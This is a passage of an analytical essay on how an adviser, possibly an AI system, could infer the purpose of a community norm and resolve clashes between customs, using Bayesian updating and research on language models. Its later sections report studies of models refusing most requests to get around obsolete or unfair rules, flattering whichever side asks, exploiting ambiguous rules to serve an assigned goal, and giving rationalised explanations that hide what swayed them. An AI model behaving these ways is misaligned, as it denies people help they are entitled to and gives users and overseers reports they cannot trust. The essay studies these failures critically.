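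Alternatively, the adviser could say that A has an interest in keeping its whole system of norms legible, meaning that members can see whether people still enforce it, or in keeping A distinct from its neighbors. But if that interest is at stake wherever a member of A eats, B can claim the same interest in its own norms, and nearly every clash becomes a true conflict. Under Currie's fifth step, the adviser then applies the rule of whoever's dining room it is, which is close to the old location rule that interest analysis was supposed to replace.

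The adviser can avoid this by asking who would notice. In the silly-rules model, members learn by watching how bystanders behave. If the guest is the only person from A at the table, no other member learns anything from her plate. A marker may matter more when outsiders are present, as long as somebody recognizes it. Assuming again that B's norm is for thanking the cook, who is sitting at the table, the possibilities look like this:

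| Why people in A leave food | Does A have something at stake at B's table? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To signal that they have finished | No, because B's host doesn't rely on that signal | False conflict: finish the food |
| To show who belongs to A | Yes, if someone there recognizes the sign | True conflict |
| To prove commitment by a small sacrifice | Yes, if people in A would find out | True conflict |
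| Because an empty plate feels wrong | Only the guest's own comfort | Ask the guest |
| To feed servants they no longer have | No | False conflict: finish the food |
| To let members see that A still enforces its rules | Yes, if other members of A are there | True conflict |

Even true conflicts are usually mild. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise AI systems to put important rules first, and to compromise on silly ones, when following every rule would be very burdensome. Their advice concerns rules within one group, but it makes sense here too. If A benefits from having many such rules, one exception does it little harm, and the guest can still show where she comes from in another way. Exceptions matter more if the same people have to make them every day. An adviser could therefore give an unexplained norm a little weight at first, and more if the group's members have already given way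 many times.

### Chesterton's fence and Hayek's rules

Some writers think that people should be much more reluctant to set aside a rule they can't explain. In *The Thing* (1929), the English essayist G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A wiser reformer won't allow this until the first can say what the fence is for, because somebody took the trouble to build it and presumably had a reason.

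Chesterton's advice to learn a fence's purpose before removing it is good for fences, but people mostly create customs by accident. If a custom never had a purpose, no reformer could meet his condition, and the custom could never be removed. It would be fairer to let the reformer explain how the custom arose instead, as the Henrichs did for the custom about freshwater eels.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason to defer to norms even if nobody designed them. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books, he argued that groups adopt many rules without understanding them. Groups with more useful rules prosper and attract imitators, he thought, so the surviving rules reflect more experience than any one person could have. He accepted that people may criticize and change particular rules, but thought they should follow most of them without demanding a justification.

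The best example in Hayek's favor is the habit of adding ash to maize, which protects people from pellagra. Köster and colleagues note that the Latin American groups who do this generally can't explain it except by saying it is their tradition, so a reformer might well persuade them to stop.

But Hayek's argument is only as strong as the selection behind a particular rule. Poor nutrition can ruin a community, but a wasted potato hardly affects which communities prosper. A rule can also last because it suits the people who can enforce it. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* gives norms about gender roles as an example of norms that don't always benefit society. Circumstances can also change faster than rules. In *Bhe*, a judge who deferred to male primogeniture because it had lasted so long would have let the heir sell the dependants' home.

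Deference also can't settle a clash between two customs, since B's hosts may be just as unable to explain why guests should finish their food. Chesterton and Hayek were mainly worried about people who want to abolish rules, and a guest who clears her plate once doesn't abolish her community's custom. The fish taboos on Yasawa are different, because a single exception could poison someone.

An adviser who tells thousands of guests from A to finish their food comes much closer to removing the norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a similar question about AI systems. If large numbers of them join human groups and ignore silly rules, people may have fewer chances to see whether bystanders still enforce any norms. But if the systems enforce silly rules, they could make arbitrary norms rigid and less useful as signals.

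## How well can AI systems infer the purposes behind norms?

An AI system that advises thousands of guests from A should have some idea what their custom is for before it tells them to ignore it. Finding that out takes several skills. Researchers have mostly tested these one at a time, and few studies have tested whether AI systems can infer a norm's purpose. The systems do well when someone tells them a rule's purpose, but much less well when they have to work out an unfamiliar norm by watching people.

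### How the inference could work

An adviser, whether a person or an AI system, could go through four steps:

1. Gather cases in which people follow the norm, exceptions that the community allows, and sanctions, meaning what happens to people who break it. Breaches that nobody minds are evidence too.
2. List candidate purposes, including the possibility that the norm has none.
3. Work out how likely each observation would be if a given candidate were correct.
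4. Raise the probability of the candidates that made the observations likely, and lower the probability of the others.

The adviser can then look for a case on which the leading candidates disagree, find out what people do in it, and update again.

This is a more gradual version of the boundary test that courts applied to guest statutes. A bad fit makes a purpose less likely without ruling it out, and the more surprising the bad fit, the more it counts. Vague purposes gain little support from the procedure. If A's custom is for "showing respect", people eating alone might leave food or finish it, so neither observation would support that purpose much.

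Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the exact calculation for the fourth step:

P(purpose | observation) = P(observation | purpose) × P(purpose) ÷ P(observation)

The left side is the probability of a purpose given the observation. To get it, we multiply how likely the observation would be under that purpose by how likely the purpose seemed beforehand. We then divide by the sum of these products for all the candidate purposes, so that their probabilities add up to 100 percent.

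*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that modeled agents inferring a community's shared rules from other people's behavior and violations. Inferring a rule's purpose requires a further step, because several purposes could explain the same rule.

### The plate example in numbers

Suppose an adviser wants to know what function leaving food serves for people in A. The adviser considers three functions and the possibility that the custom is just a habit. Then the adviser learns that people in A usually finish their food when they eat alone. All the numbers in this example are invented.

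| Candidate purpose | Probability before | Chance that people finish when alone | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring hosts | 40% | 90% | 0.36 | 57% |
| Training restraint | 30% | 20% | 0.06 | 10% |
| Marking membership | 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 25% |
| None | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 8% |

The products add up to 0.63, so the new probability of reassurance is 0.36 ÷ 0.63, or 57 percent. The probability of restraint falls from 30 to 10 percent, because people can practice restraint just as well when eating alone. If people had left food when alone, it would have risen to 65 percent.

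Watching people from A eat alone hardly helps distinguish reassurance from membership, since neither a host nor a fellow member is there to see the plate. A restaurant meal with people from B is a better test, because there is still no host to reassure but there are outsiders to notice. Suppose people from A do leave food there, and the chance of this is 20 percent if the purpose is reassurance, 80 percent if it is restraint or membership, and 50 percent if there is no purpose. The probability of membership then rises to 47 percent and that of reassurance drops to 26 percent, with restraint now at 18 percent and no purpose at 9 percent.

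The adviser may not need to do more research on A, because it is easier to ask who is coming to dinner at B's. If the norm's purpose is restraint, A has a stake wherever the guest eats. If its purpose is to show membership, A has a stake at B's table only if someone there would recognize the sign. The chance that A has a stake is 18 percent if nobody there would recognize it and almost two-thirds if somebody would.

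Multiplying in a second observation assumes that it adds new information, but ten members of one family who all finish when alone may be closer to one observation than to ten. The table also assumes that the custom has a single purpose. If the cooks and the elders might both be right, the adviser should add "reassurance and restraint together" as another candidate.

People will also start from different probabilities, but these differences matter less as evidence comes in. Someone who initially gave restraint 60 percent, reassurance 20 percent, and the other two candidates 10 percent each would give restraint only 28 percent after learning that people finish when alone.

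Disagreement about the third column is harder to resolve. An elder might say that people in A take small portions when they eat alone, so a restrained person would be expected to finish. If we accept this and raise the 20 percent to 80, the probability of restraint stays at about 30 percent, and the observation is almost no evidence for or against it. The elder may be right, but anyone who changes these figures after seeing the evidence can protect a favorite purpose indefinitely, so the adviser should write them down beforehand.

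### Applying a purpose that someone supplies

The third step is to work out what follows from a purpose, and language models are fairly good at the simplest version of this. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) gave people and models short stories about rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers. A customer with a noisy dog violates both the wording and the purpose of the rule, and a customer with no animal violates neither. A customer with a well-behaved guide dog violates only the wording, and one with a squawking parrot violates only the purpose.

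The first study compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Models might have memorized published stories, so the researchers also wrote new ones after the models' training data ended. Both people and models considered the wording and the purpose in old and new stories. Unexpectedly, people relied slightly less on the wording in the new stories. All four models shifted in the same direction, which would be hard to explain by memorization.

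The researchers then varied the instructions and reversed the answer scale for GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. Each model's average judgments still correlated with people's (median 0.91, minimum 0.78). In a later study, the judgments of newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also depended on both wording and purpose. Allowing these models to reason for longer usually made little difference.

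These are good results, but the stories state each rule's purpose, so the models never had to infer it. The models' answers also varied less than people's, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness settings to match people as closely as possible. A system that gives nearly the same answer every time could easily hide a real disagreement among the people of A. When Nunes and colleagues read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, most of it concerned the rule's wording, even in cases where someone had violated only its purpose, and few of the samples mentioned the purpose. So reading a model's reasoning may not reveal which purpose, if any, affected its answer.

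### Predicting what people find acceptable

Explaining a norm requires knowing what it is, and AI models can predict the norms of everyday life in the United States very well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used 555 scenarios, such as singing in an elevator or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios for appropriateness, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, estimated the average rating for each scenario with an average error of 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each more accurate than at least 96 percent of them.

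The comparison favors the models because they had an easier task. The researchers asked the models to predict the average rating but asked people for their own ratings. Someone who enjoys public singing and rates it accordingly counts as inaccurate, even if they know that most Americans dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. That is partly true, but the comparison would have been fairer if people had also predicted the average.

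Some of the models' mistakes look like failures to think about what a norm is for. GPT-4.5 rated mumbling at the movies at 1.3, while people gave it 4.0. The researchers point out that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a theater. If the norm against talking at the movies exists so that others can hear the film, mumbling breaks it less than talking normally does. GPT-4.5 also rated reading in church at 2.7, while people gave it 6.4, probably because they thought of hymnals and prayer books. These explanations are guesses, but they fit the pattern of the errors.

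The models also tended to make mistakes in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. An adviser who checks one model's answer against another's therefore has less reason to trust their agreement than if their errors were independent.

### Differences between societies

A and B clash because their norms differ, and models are much worse at predicting such differences. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating people in a given society would give to each of 150 scenarios from the survey of 90 societies described earlier. They then compared these estimates with the survey's ratings.

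All four models underestimated how much the societies differed. Their estimates varied between societies 43 to 49 percent as much as the survey results did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For each scenario, the researchers correlated a model's estimates with the survey results across societies, and the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33. Correcting for noise in the data raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

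The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking or reading a newspaper. More generally, they did better when people objected to the behavior as vulgar. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences of that kind. If so, the models could do poorly on table manners like A's, since few people write about things like a leftover potato.

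Asking in the local language slightly raised the average correlations, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models, in either English or Arabic, reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where researchers had used the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest.

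The survey's participants were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy, so the student sample is unlikely to be the main problem. The results also don't prove that the models lack the knowledge, because asking differently might bring out more of it.

An adviser who relies on a model's memory in the first step may therefore miss clashes, because A and B will look more alike than they are. The adviser may also misjudge how strongly each side feels.

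The obvious remedy is to give the system information about the community, but that information has to be correct. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan with several errors, and the model has to advise how to give feedback. The correct answer, based on a published profile of the country, is to point out the errors indirectly. In one version of the test, the prompt also falsely stated that people in Thailand generally criticize others directly.

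The table shows how often the models gave advice that matched the country's profile.

| Model | Country named | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 92.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.2% | 93.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 74.5% | 95.5% | 42.9% |

A false statement of a norm often led the models to give wrong answers where they could otherwise have answered correctly. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama from using the false statement's words in its answers, its share of correct answers in a test sample rose from 18 to 58 percent, almost exactly its score when no norm had been stated. These models treat a single statement as conclusive instead of weighing it against their prior knowledge, as Bayes' rule requires.

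All three are fairly small, openly available models, and much stronger ones exist. The largest of the three resisted the false norms best, so the strongest models may do better. Training on examples with false norms also raised their scores in that condition to between 85 and 93 percent. Until someone tests stronger systems this way, though, an adviser should be careful about pasting one traveler's account of A into a prompt.

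### Explaining a custom

Igbo is a language and culture of southern Nigeria. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) built CAB-Igbo, a test of 296 questions about customs, food, funerals, proverbs and family life. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. Native speakers checked every question. Models answered each question twice, first by choosing from four options and then by explaining the answer in two to four sentences. An Igbo linguist graded the explanations for a sample of 59 questions, which the researchers asked in English, Igbo and a mixture of the two.

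Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, picked the right option 97.2 percent of the time on those questions but gave a fully correct explanation only 26.0 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0 percent of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2.3 percent of the time. No model except Gemini exceeded 4.5 percent on explanations.

The multiple-choice questions may have been too easy. A 2024 Llama model got 99 percent of them right in English. One question concerns a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, and a wrong option says that people must divide everything into equal individual portions. A model can reject that answer without knowing anything about the Igbo. Arif and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. The models they tested chose the right behavior from two options more often than they recommended it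 in their own words.

The exact figure of 26 percent is less certain, because it depends on one grader and a small sample. The models are also old. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, which might explain Igbo customs far better. Gemini's explanations were more accurate when the questions were in Igbo than in English, so the language of the question may also matter for some models.

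Uzor and colleagues also tried using Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the other models' explanations. Its ratings of the language closely matched the linguist's, but its ratings of whether the content was true hardly matched and were too generous. If an adviser asks one AI system to check another's account of a custom, the checker may likewise rate the account too highly because it sounds right.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can infer purposes. Knowing what a proverb teaches or what a broken kola nut means is knowing what community members say about it, and a model can pick up their testimony from books. An adviser most needs to infer a purpose when nobody has written the answer down.

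### Learning an unfamiliar norm

Researchers invent silly rules to test whether models can learn a norm from scratch. After the baseline agents failed in the community debate described earlier, Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer, the agent trying to join the debate, an extra component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's reply to match them. The component, powered by GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B, helped considerably.

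But the newcomer also copied habits unrelated to the norm. In one case the community required only a particular symbol, while individual agents had quirks such as using a triangle or the made-up word "velmish". The component treated the symbol and all the quirks as required in every message. Some versions compared messages the community had accepted with ones it had rejected, which should have revealed the difference, but they still copied such habits, though somewhat less.

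Wynn and colleagues next limited replies to 200 words and gave some agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying them left less room for the rest of the reply. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The models kept copying and ran out of room, so they followed the norm less often and got more of the debate questions wrong. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three, norm-following and accuracy both fell by more than half.

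Stronger models make this mistake less often. Li and colleagues put newcomers in simulated places, such as a café or a clothing store, where 50 hidden norms governed behavior such as which door to use or how to line up. Anyone who broke a norm was marked with a red X that everyone could see. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the newcomer had to complete two errands without breaking a norm.

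| Newcomer | Errands completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did well when it knew the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. The human score counts only the best attempt at each of 25 norms, so an average person would score lower. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then, including the Claude Fable series and GPT-6.

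To check for copying, the researchers gave all the other agents an unrelated habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had mastered. The model never misidentified the habit as the norm. It completed every errand without a violation for six of the eight norms, though the habit apparently disrupted its performance on the other two. So indiscriminate copying isn't a fixed limit of language models, although this test covered only norms the model had already mastered.

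The more serious problem for inferring purposes was that the models ignored much of the evidence from other agents' behavior. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they watched people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without anyone receiving a red X, but it gave up the belief only after it received a red X for its own next mistake.

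Under Bayes' rule, even a few unpunished breaches should have made that belief very unlikely. The same kind of evidence can help identify a norm's purpose. If hosts in A never mind when a child finishes her food, or when a guest finishes at a restaurant, that helps show whether the norm is about reassurance or restraint. An attentive guest could notice this, but a system that learns mainly from being told off would have to offend many hosts to learn it.

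Real groups show disapproval less clearly than a red X does. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed models in simulated group chats with hidden norms, such as answering bad news with a dark joke instead of sympathy. When the others objected to something the model had done, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down 84 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80 percent. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so 58 to 72 percent of the time. Models generally responded better to direct criticism than to mockery.

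An apology counted as backing down, so a model could do well on this measure without identifying which rule it had broken. A second measure is more informative. Claude and Gemini made fewer mistakes after their first one when they had seen more examples of the norm beforehand, while the other four models showed no such pattern. Models also had trouble departing from their usual forms of address, complying 99 percent of the time when a group wanted informal ones but only 64 percent when it wanted formal ones.

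### Testing whether a system can find the purpose

These experiments measure skills that an adviser would need, but success at all of them wouldn't show that a system can work out why people have a norm. One task in another recent test, *NORMCRAFT* (2026), comes close to measuring that ability. It gives a model a story and asks it to state, in one sentence, the rule of conduct that the story illustrates. But a model could correctly answer "guests should leave some food" without being able to work out why people have that rule.

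An experiment on purposes could begin with simulated communities, where researchers know the answer because they put it there. In every community, guests would leave food at ordinary dinners. In some, the custom would persist because hosts invite back the guests who reassure them. In others it would persist because it trains restraint or marks members, and in the rest people would simply copy their parents. The experiment would then go as follows:

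1. The system reads a record of dinners, exceptions and sanctions, and gives a probability for each candidate purpose, including none.
2. It asks for a few more observations of its choice, such as what people do when they eat alone, and updates its probabilities.
3. It predicts how members will behave and what they will mind in new situations, including a meal with hosts from another community.
4. Human participants do the same task with the same instructions.

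Since the researchers built the communities, they could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule and compare the system's answers with them. A system that was 95 percent sure the purpose was reassurance, when the record supported only 57 percent, would lose points even if reassurance was the right answer. The second step would show whether the system can tell a useful observation from a useless one. Some records should include the traps found in earlier experiments, such as irrelevant habits, unpunished breaches and a member who states the wrong purpose.

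The researchers should also run a version in which the system reads only a one-line description of the custom. If its answers are just as good without the record, it is guessing a plausible purpose, as an outsider could. Giving the same custom different purposes in different communities would also help, because no single guess could then be right for all of them.

Simulated people are simpler than real ones, so a second part should use real customs, preferably ones that nobody has described online. Nobody knows the purpose of a real custom for certain, but researchers could ask community members to judge a set of cases, show the system half of the judgments, and see how well it predicts the rest. It should predict those better than a system that has seen only the rule.

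Members could also grade the system's explanations, although they may disagree about the right answer. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, suggest a way to handle such disagreement in literature, where scholars often prefer different readings of a passage but can agree that a reading is well supported. Experts would separately judge whether an answer contains errors, how well its evidence supports it (including how it deals with alternatives), and how plausible it is. For A, an elder who favors restraint could give a low score for plausibility and still admit that the case for reassurance was well argued. The study would need several graders from different parts of the community, since elders and cooks might grade differently.

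Hershcovich and colleagues also want to test how a system responds to criticism, and warn that some systems may give up a sound interpretation whenever anyone challenges it. A grader could raise one good objection, such as a case the explanation doesn't fit, and one without substance, such as "I don't think that's right." The system should change its answer only in response to the good objection. This matters for advice about norms because the person asking often hopes for a particular answer.

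For now, the results suggest dividing the work between the AI system and the adviser. A current system can probably propose purposes the adviser hadn't thought of and work out which observation would distinguish between them. The adviser should get that observation from people in A and keep a written record of the probabilities so that someone else can check them.

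## Why might a system find the purpose that suits it, and what would prevent that?

A written record of probabilities lets someone else check the adviser's arithmetic, but it can't reveal a purpose that nobody listed. An adviser can follow every step honestly and still arrive at a convenient purpose, one attributed to a norm because it gives the result the adviser prefers, not because the evidence favors it. AI systems can make this mistake, and some also make the opposite one, upholding a rule regardless of its purpose.

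### How an honest search can go wrong

The simplest way for a system to find the purpose that suits it is to leave out a candidate. In the earlier calculation, the adviser learned that people in A finish their food when they eat alone but leave some at a restaurant with people from B. Suppose the adviser had never considered that leaving food might mark membership in A. The table shows the result when membership's initial 20 percent is divided among the other candidates in proportion to their initial probabilities and nothing else changes.

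| Candidate purpose | Chance of both observations | Final probability, full list | Final probability, membership left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring hosts | 18% | 26% | 50% |
| Training restraint | 16% | 18% | 33% |
| Marking membership | 64% | 47% | Not considered |
| None | 25% | 9% | 17% |

If someone at B's table would recognize the sign, the chance of a true conflict is again almost two-thirds under the full list. With membership left out, only restraint gives A a stake, so the chance is one-third. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but with the shorter list the adviser will probably tell the guest to finish her food.

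More evidence wouldn't fix the omission, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between candidates on the list. But the second column shows that none of the remaining candidates predicts the two observations better than a pair of coin tosses would, so the adviser should suspect that the list is incomplete.

Stopping early can have the same effect, because it's tempting to keep looking only until the answer is welcome. When the adviser knew only that people finish when alone, reassurance was at 57 percent and the chance that A had a stake was about 35 percent. An adviser who hoped to let the guest finish might have stopped there, but the restaurant observation reversed the result.

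The adviser also decides how broadly to state a purpose. Stating a purpose as broadly as "showing consideration" already removed the conflict over the plate, and restraint can be defined just as loosely. It can mean "eating less than you want at every meal", which one dinner violates, or "being moderate in general", which one dinner hardly affects. Neither description is false, so an adviser can pick the useful one without feeling dishonest.

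Finally, outsiders tend to explain a foreign norm by values they already know. Suppose people in A leave food for their ancestors. A system trained on far more text about pleasing hosts than about feeding the dead might never list the second purpose. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. In one of its examples, a manager asks which job applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or getting on with the team, but the model may pick one meaning without mentioning the others. A system that tells a guest her custom is "really about consideration" may be doing the same thing.

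### What pushes the search in one direction

If these choices were random, they would produce errors in both directions. They may not be random, partly because models tend to please whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes one form of this, "moral sycophancy", in which a model takes the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for it with 1,591 pairs of posts describing the same quarrel from opposite sides, and counts how often a model tells both people that they weren't at fault. An adviser with this habit might tell a guest who wants to finish her food that A's norm only reassures hosts. If her disapproving aunt asked about the same dinner, it might say that the norm teaches restraint.

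The usual explanation, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) summarizes, is that people give higher ratings to answers that affirm them, so training on those ratings rewards agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* gives a reason to doubt that this explanation is complete. In SmolLM3, a small open model, the share of answers to open-ended questions that validated the user jumped from 19 to 81 percent when the developers trained it on example answers. By the end of training, which included the stage that uses preferences, the share had fallen to 74 percent. If other models are similar, changing how people rate answers wouldn't be enough to stop models from habitually agreeing with users.

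*SyPS* (2026) found that signs of confidence, distress or a wish for validation in the user's message can change how sycophantic a model is. Tests that use one neutral wording may therefore understate the problem, since real guests may well write something like "I'm terrified of offending them, surely one clean plate is fine?"

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models move toward positions attributed to other sources, especially sources presented as reliable, as well as toward users' positions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as the visible part of a broader process by which models revise their judgments. Some deference is sensible, but a guest's wish to finish the food isn't evidence about what A's norm is for.

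A system is also under pressure to finish the task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that training rewards models for seeming helpful, confident and decisive, even when a case is unclear. They describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under the law, but a reader can't tell that from a yes-or-no answer.

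An adviser has an especially strong incentive to stop once it finds a false conflict, because it can then give one instruction and say that nobody loses. If it finds a true conflict, it has to ask more questions, propose a compromise or tell someone that their norm must give way. User feedback probably makes this worse. A guest may complain about a needless question, but A's elders will never hear that a system set their custom aside, so a developer who counts complaints will notice only the first mistake.

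Finding a true conflict can also be convenient. An adviser who wanted A's norm to prevail could look for an extra purpose that gives A a stake. In *Dym v. Gordon*, the concern for people in other cars gave Colorado a stake in this way.

### The hope for a disinterested interpreter

Human interpreters make the same choices, and they often care who wins. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Caputo suggests that AI could help. Members of the public would agree on principles for interpreting the law, and they would do so behind "a kind of veil of ignorance", without knowing whom the principles would favor in later cases. A model would then use these principles to check whether a judge's decision plausibly extends earlier ones. Caputo thinks a model could do this more objectively than people, because it wouldn't be trying to reach particular political outcomes.

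Some evidence supports this view. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Sympathy for the defendant didn't, though it had some influence on the human judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the pattern held in another experiment, about choice of law, in which human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes.

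Posner and Saran don't consider GPT-4o the better judge, however. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they call it a strength that human judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much as law students had.

Models don't seem to copy human partisanship automatically either. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political opinion studies using ten models. In one of the studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation had moved toward their party's position on an energy law. The models' answers didn't follow the human patterns. The closest match was GPT-4o mini on the energy law study, with a moderate correlation of 0.53.

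This is limited evidence of neutrality, because seven of the ten models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to drop them from at least one study. The researchers also cite earlier work in which models showed something like motivated reasoning when given a persona, such as a political affiliation or an occupation, but their own smaller test with demographic personas didn't reproduce the human results. This mixed evidence matters here because an adviser often has a role, such as helping the guest.

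A model's instructions or training can favor one outcome, even if Caputo is right that the model has no political career or friends to protect.

### Readings that serve a goal

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested how models respond when an ambiguous request conflicts with a goal they have been given. In one test, they told the model to keep as many gold rings or other objects as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B gave away only one object in 318 of 480 trials. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one, so it hadn't misunderstood the request.

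In another test, which comes closer to interpreting a norm, the model acted as a tax agent told to pay as little as possible under an ambiguous law. For example, a 30 percent rate might apply to anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and a 10 percent rate to everyone else. An unmarried New Yorker who has donated pays 30 percent if a donation alone is enough, but 10 percent if the higher rate is only for Texans. The researchers also ran the test with the rates swapped, so a model that always read the sentence the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o tended to choose whichever reading saved tax, though far from always.

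The researchers also asked which rate the government would prefer. These three models chose the higher rate less than 40 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 7 percent of the time. Some models reasoned that high taxes encourage avoidance or hurt the economy, so the government would want the client to pay less. This looks very much like a convenient purpose, but the client's interest may not have caused it. To test that, the researchers would have to ask the same models while they were working for the tax authority. Three mid-sized Qwen models usually said the government wanted the higher rate.

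A card game with similarly ambiguous rules avoids this problem, because an opponent obviously doesn't want the model to score more points. The stronger models identified what the opponent wanted, but several still leaned toward the reading that gave them more points. But results varied a lot between these models, all of which are now old, and those trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning mostly didn't exploit the ambiguities.

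Choi and colleagues stated the goals in the instructions, but goals can also come from training. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to recommend immediate payoffs over larger delayed ones, then gave it written principles that favored waiting. The longer they had trained it, the more often it still recommended the immediate payoff and reinterpreted the principles to justify this. The same thing happened when they reversed the two preferences. A system whose training rewarded quick, agreeable answers might similarly reinterpret A's norm, keeping the rule but changing its purpose.

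A model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favored one option. The models often switched to the hinted option and then argued for it without mentioning the hint. The most effective hint was an answer that the model appeared to have given already. Hints also worked better on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, which is a concern here because questions about purposes are more like commonsense questions.

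Even a system with no goal can give a user the answer they want if its answer depends on how they phrase the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 disputes, using nine wordings of the question. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under every wording.

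That figure exaggerates the problem for current systems. One wording asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which would confuse many people. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same judgment under at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes, and newer models are probably more consistent. But occasional inconsistency is enough to allow what the researchers call "prompt shopping", in which a guest who dislikes the first answer can rephrase her question until the system reports a false conflict.

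### Refusing to set any rule aside

A system could avoid finding convenient purposes by upholding every rule, and many models come close to doing this. For *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison, Manuali and Lazar created 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair, while the others no longer deserved obedience because, for example, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was obsolete, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. They kept only the cases in which they expected any reasonable person to see this at once. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments and landlords but also families and faith groups, so some were close to informal norms.

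Eighteen model versions from seven families refused to help in 75.4 percent of their 19,430 responses about defeated rules. Pattison and colleagues counted a sympathetic answer as a refusal if it didn't enable the user to do what they had asked about. Models still refused 59.6 percent of the time when helping required no hazardous knowledge, so danger doesn't explain most of the refusals. The models distinguished somewhat between rules, helping with 24.6 percent of requests about defeated rules and 4.2 percent of requests about fair ones.

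In 57.5 percent of the responses about defeated rules, the model considered whether the rule still deserved obedience, and more than half of the refusals did so. The true shares are probably lower, since the AI system that classified the responses found these discussions more often than human reviewers did. So a model can recognize that a rule has a weak claim to obedience and then advise the user as if that weakness didn't matter. At B's table, such a system might agree that leaving food reassures hosts only in A, and then tell the guest to leave some anyway.

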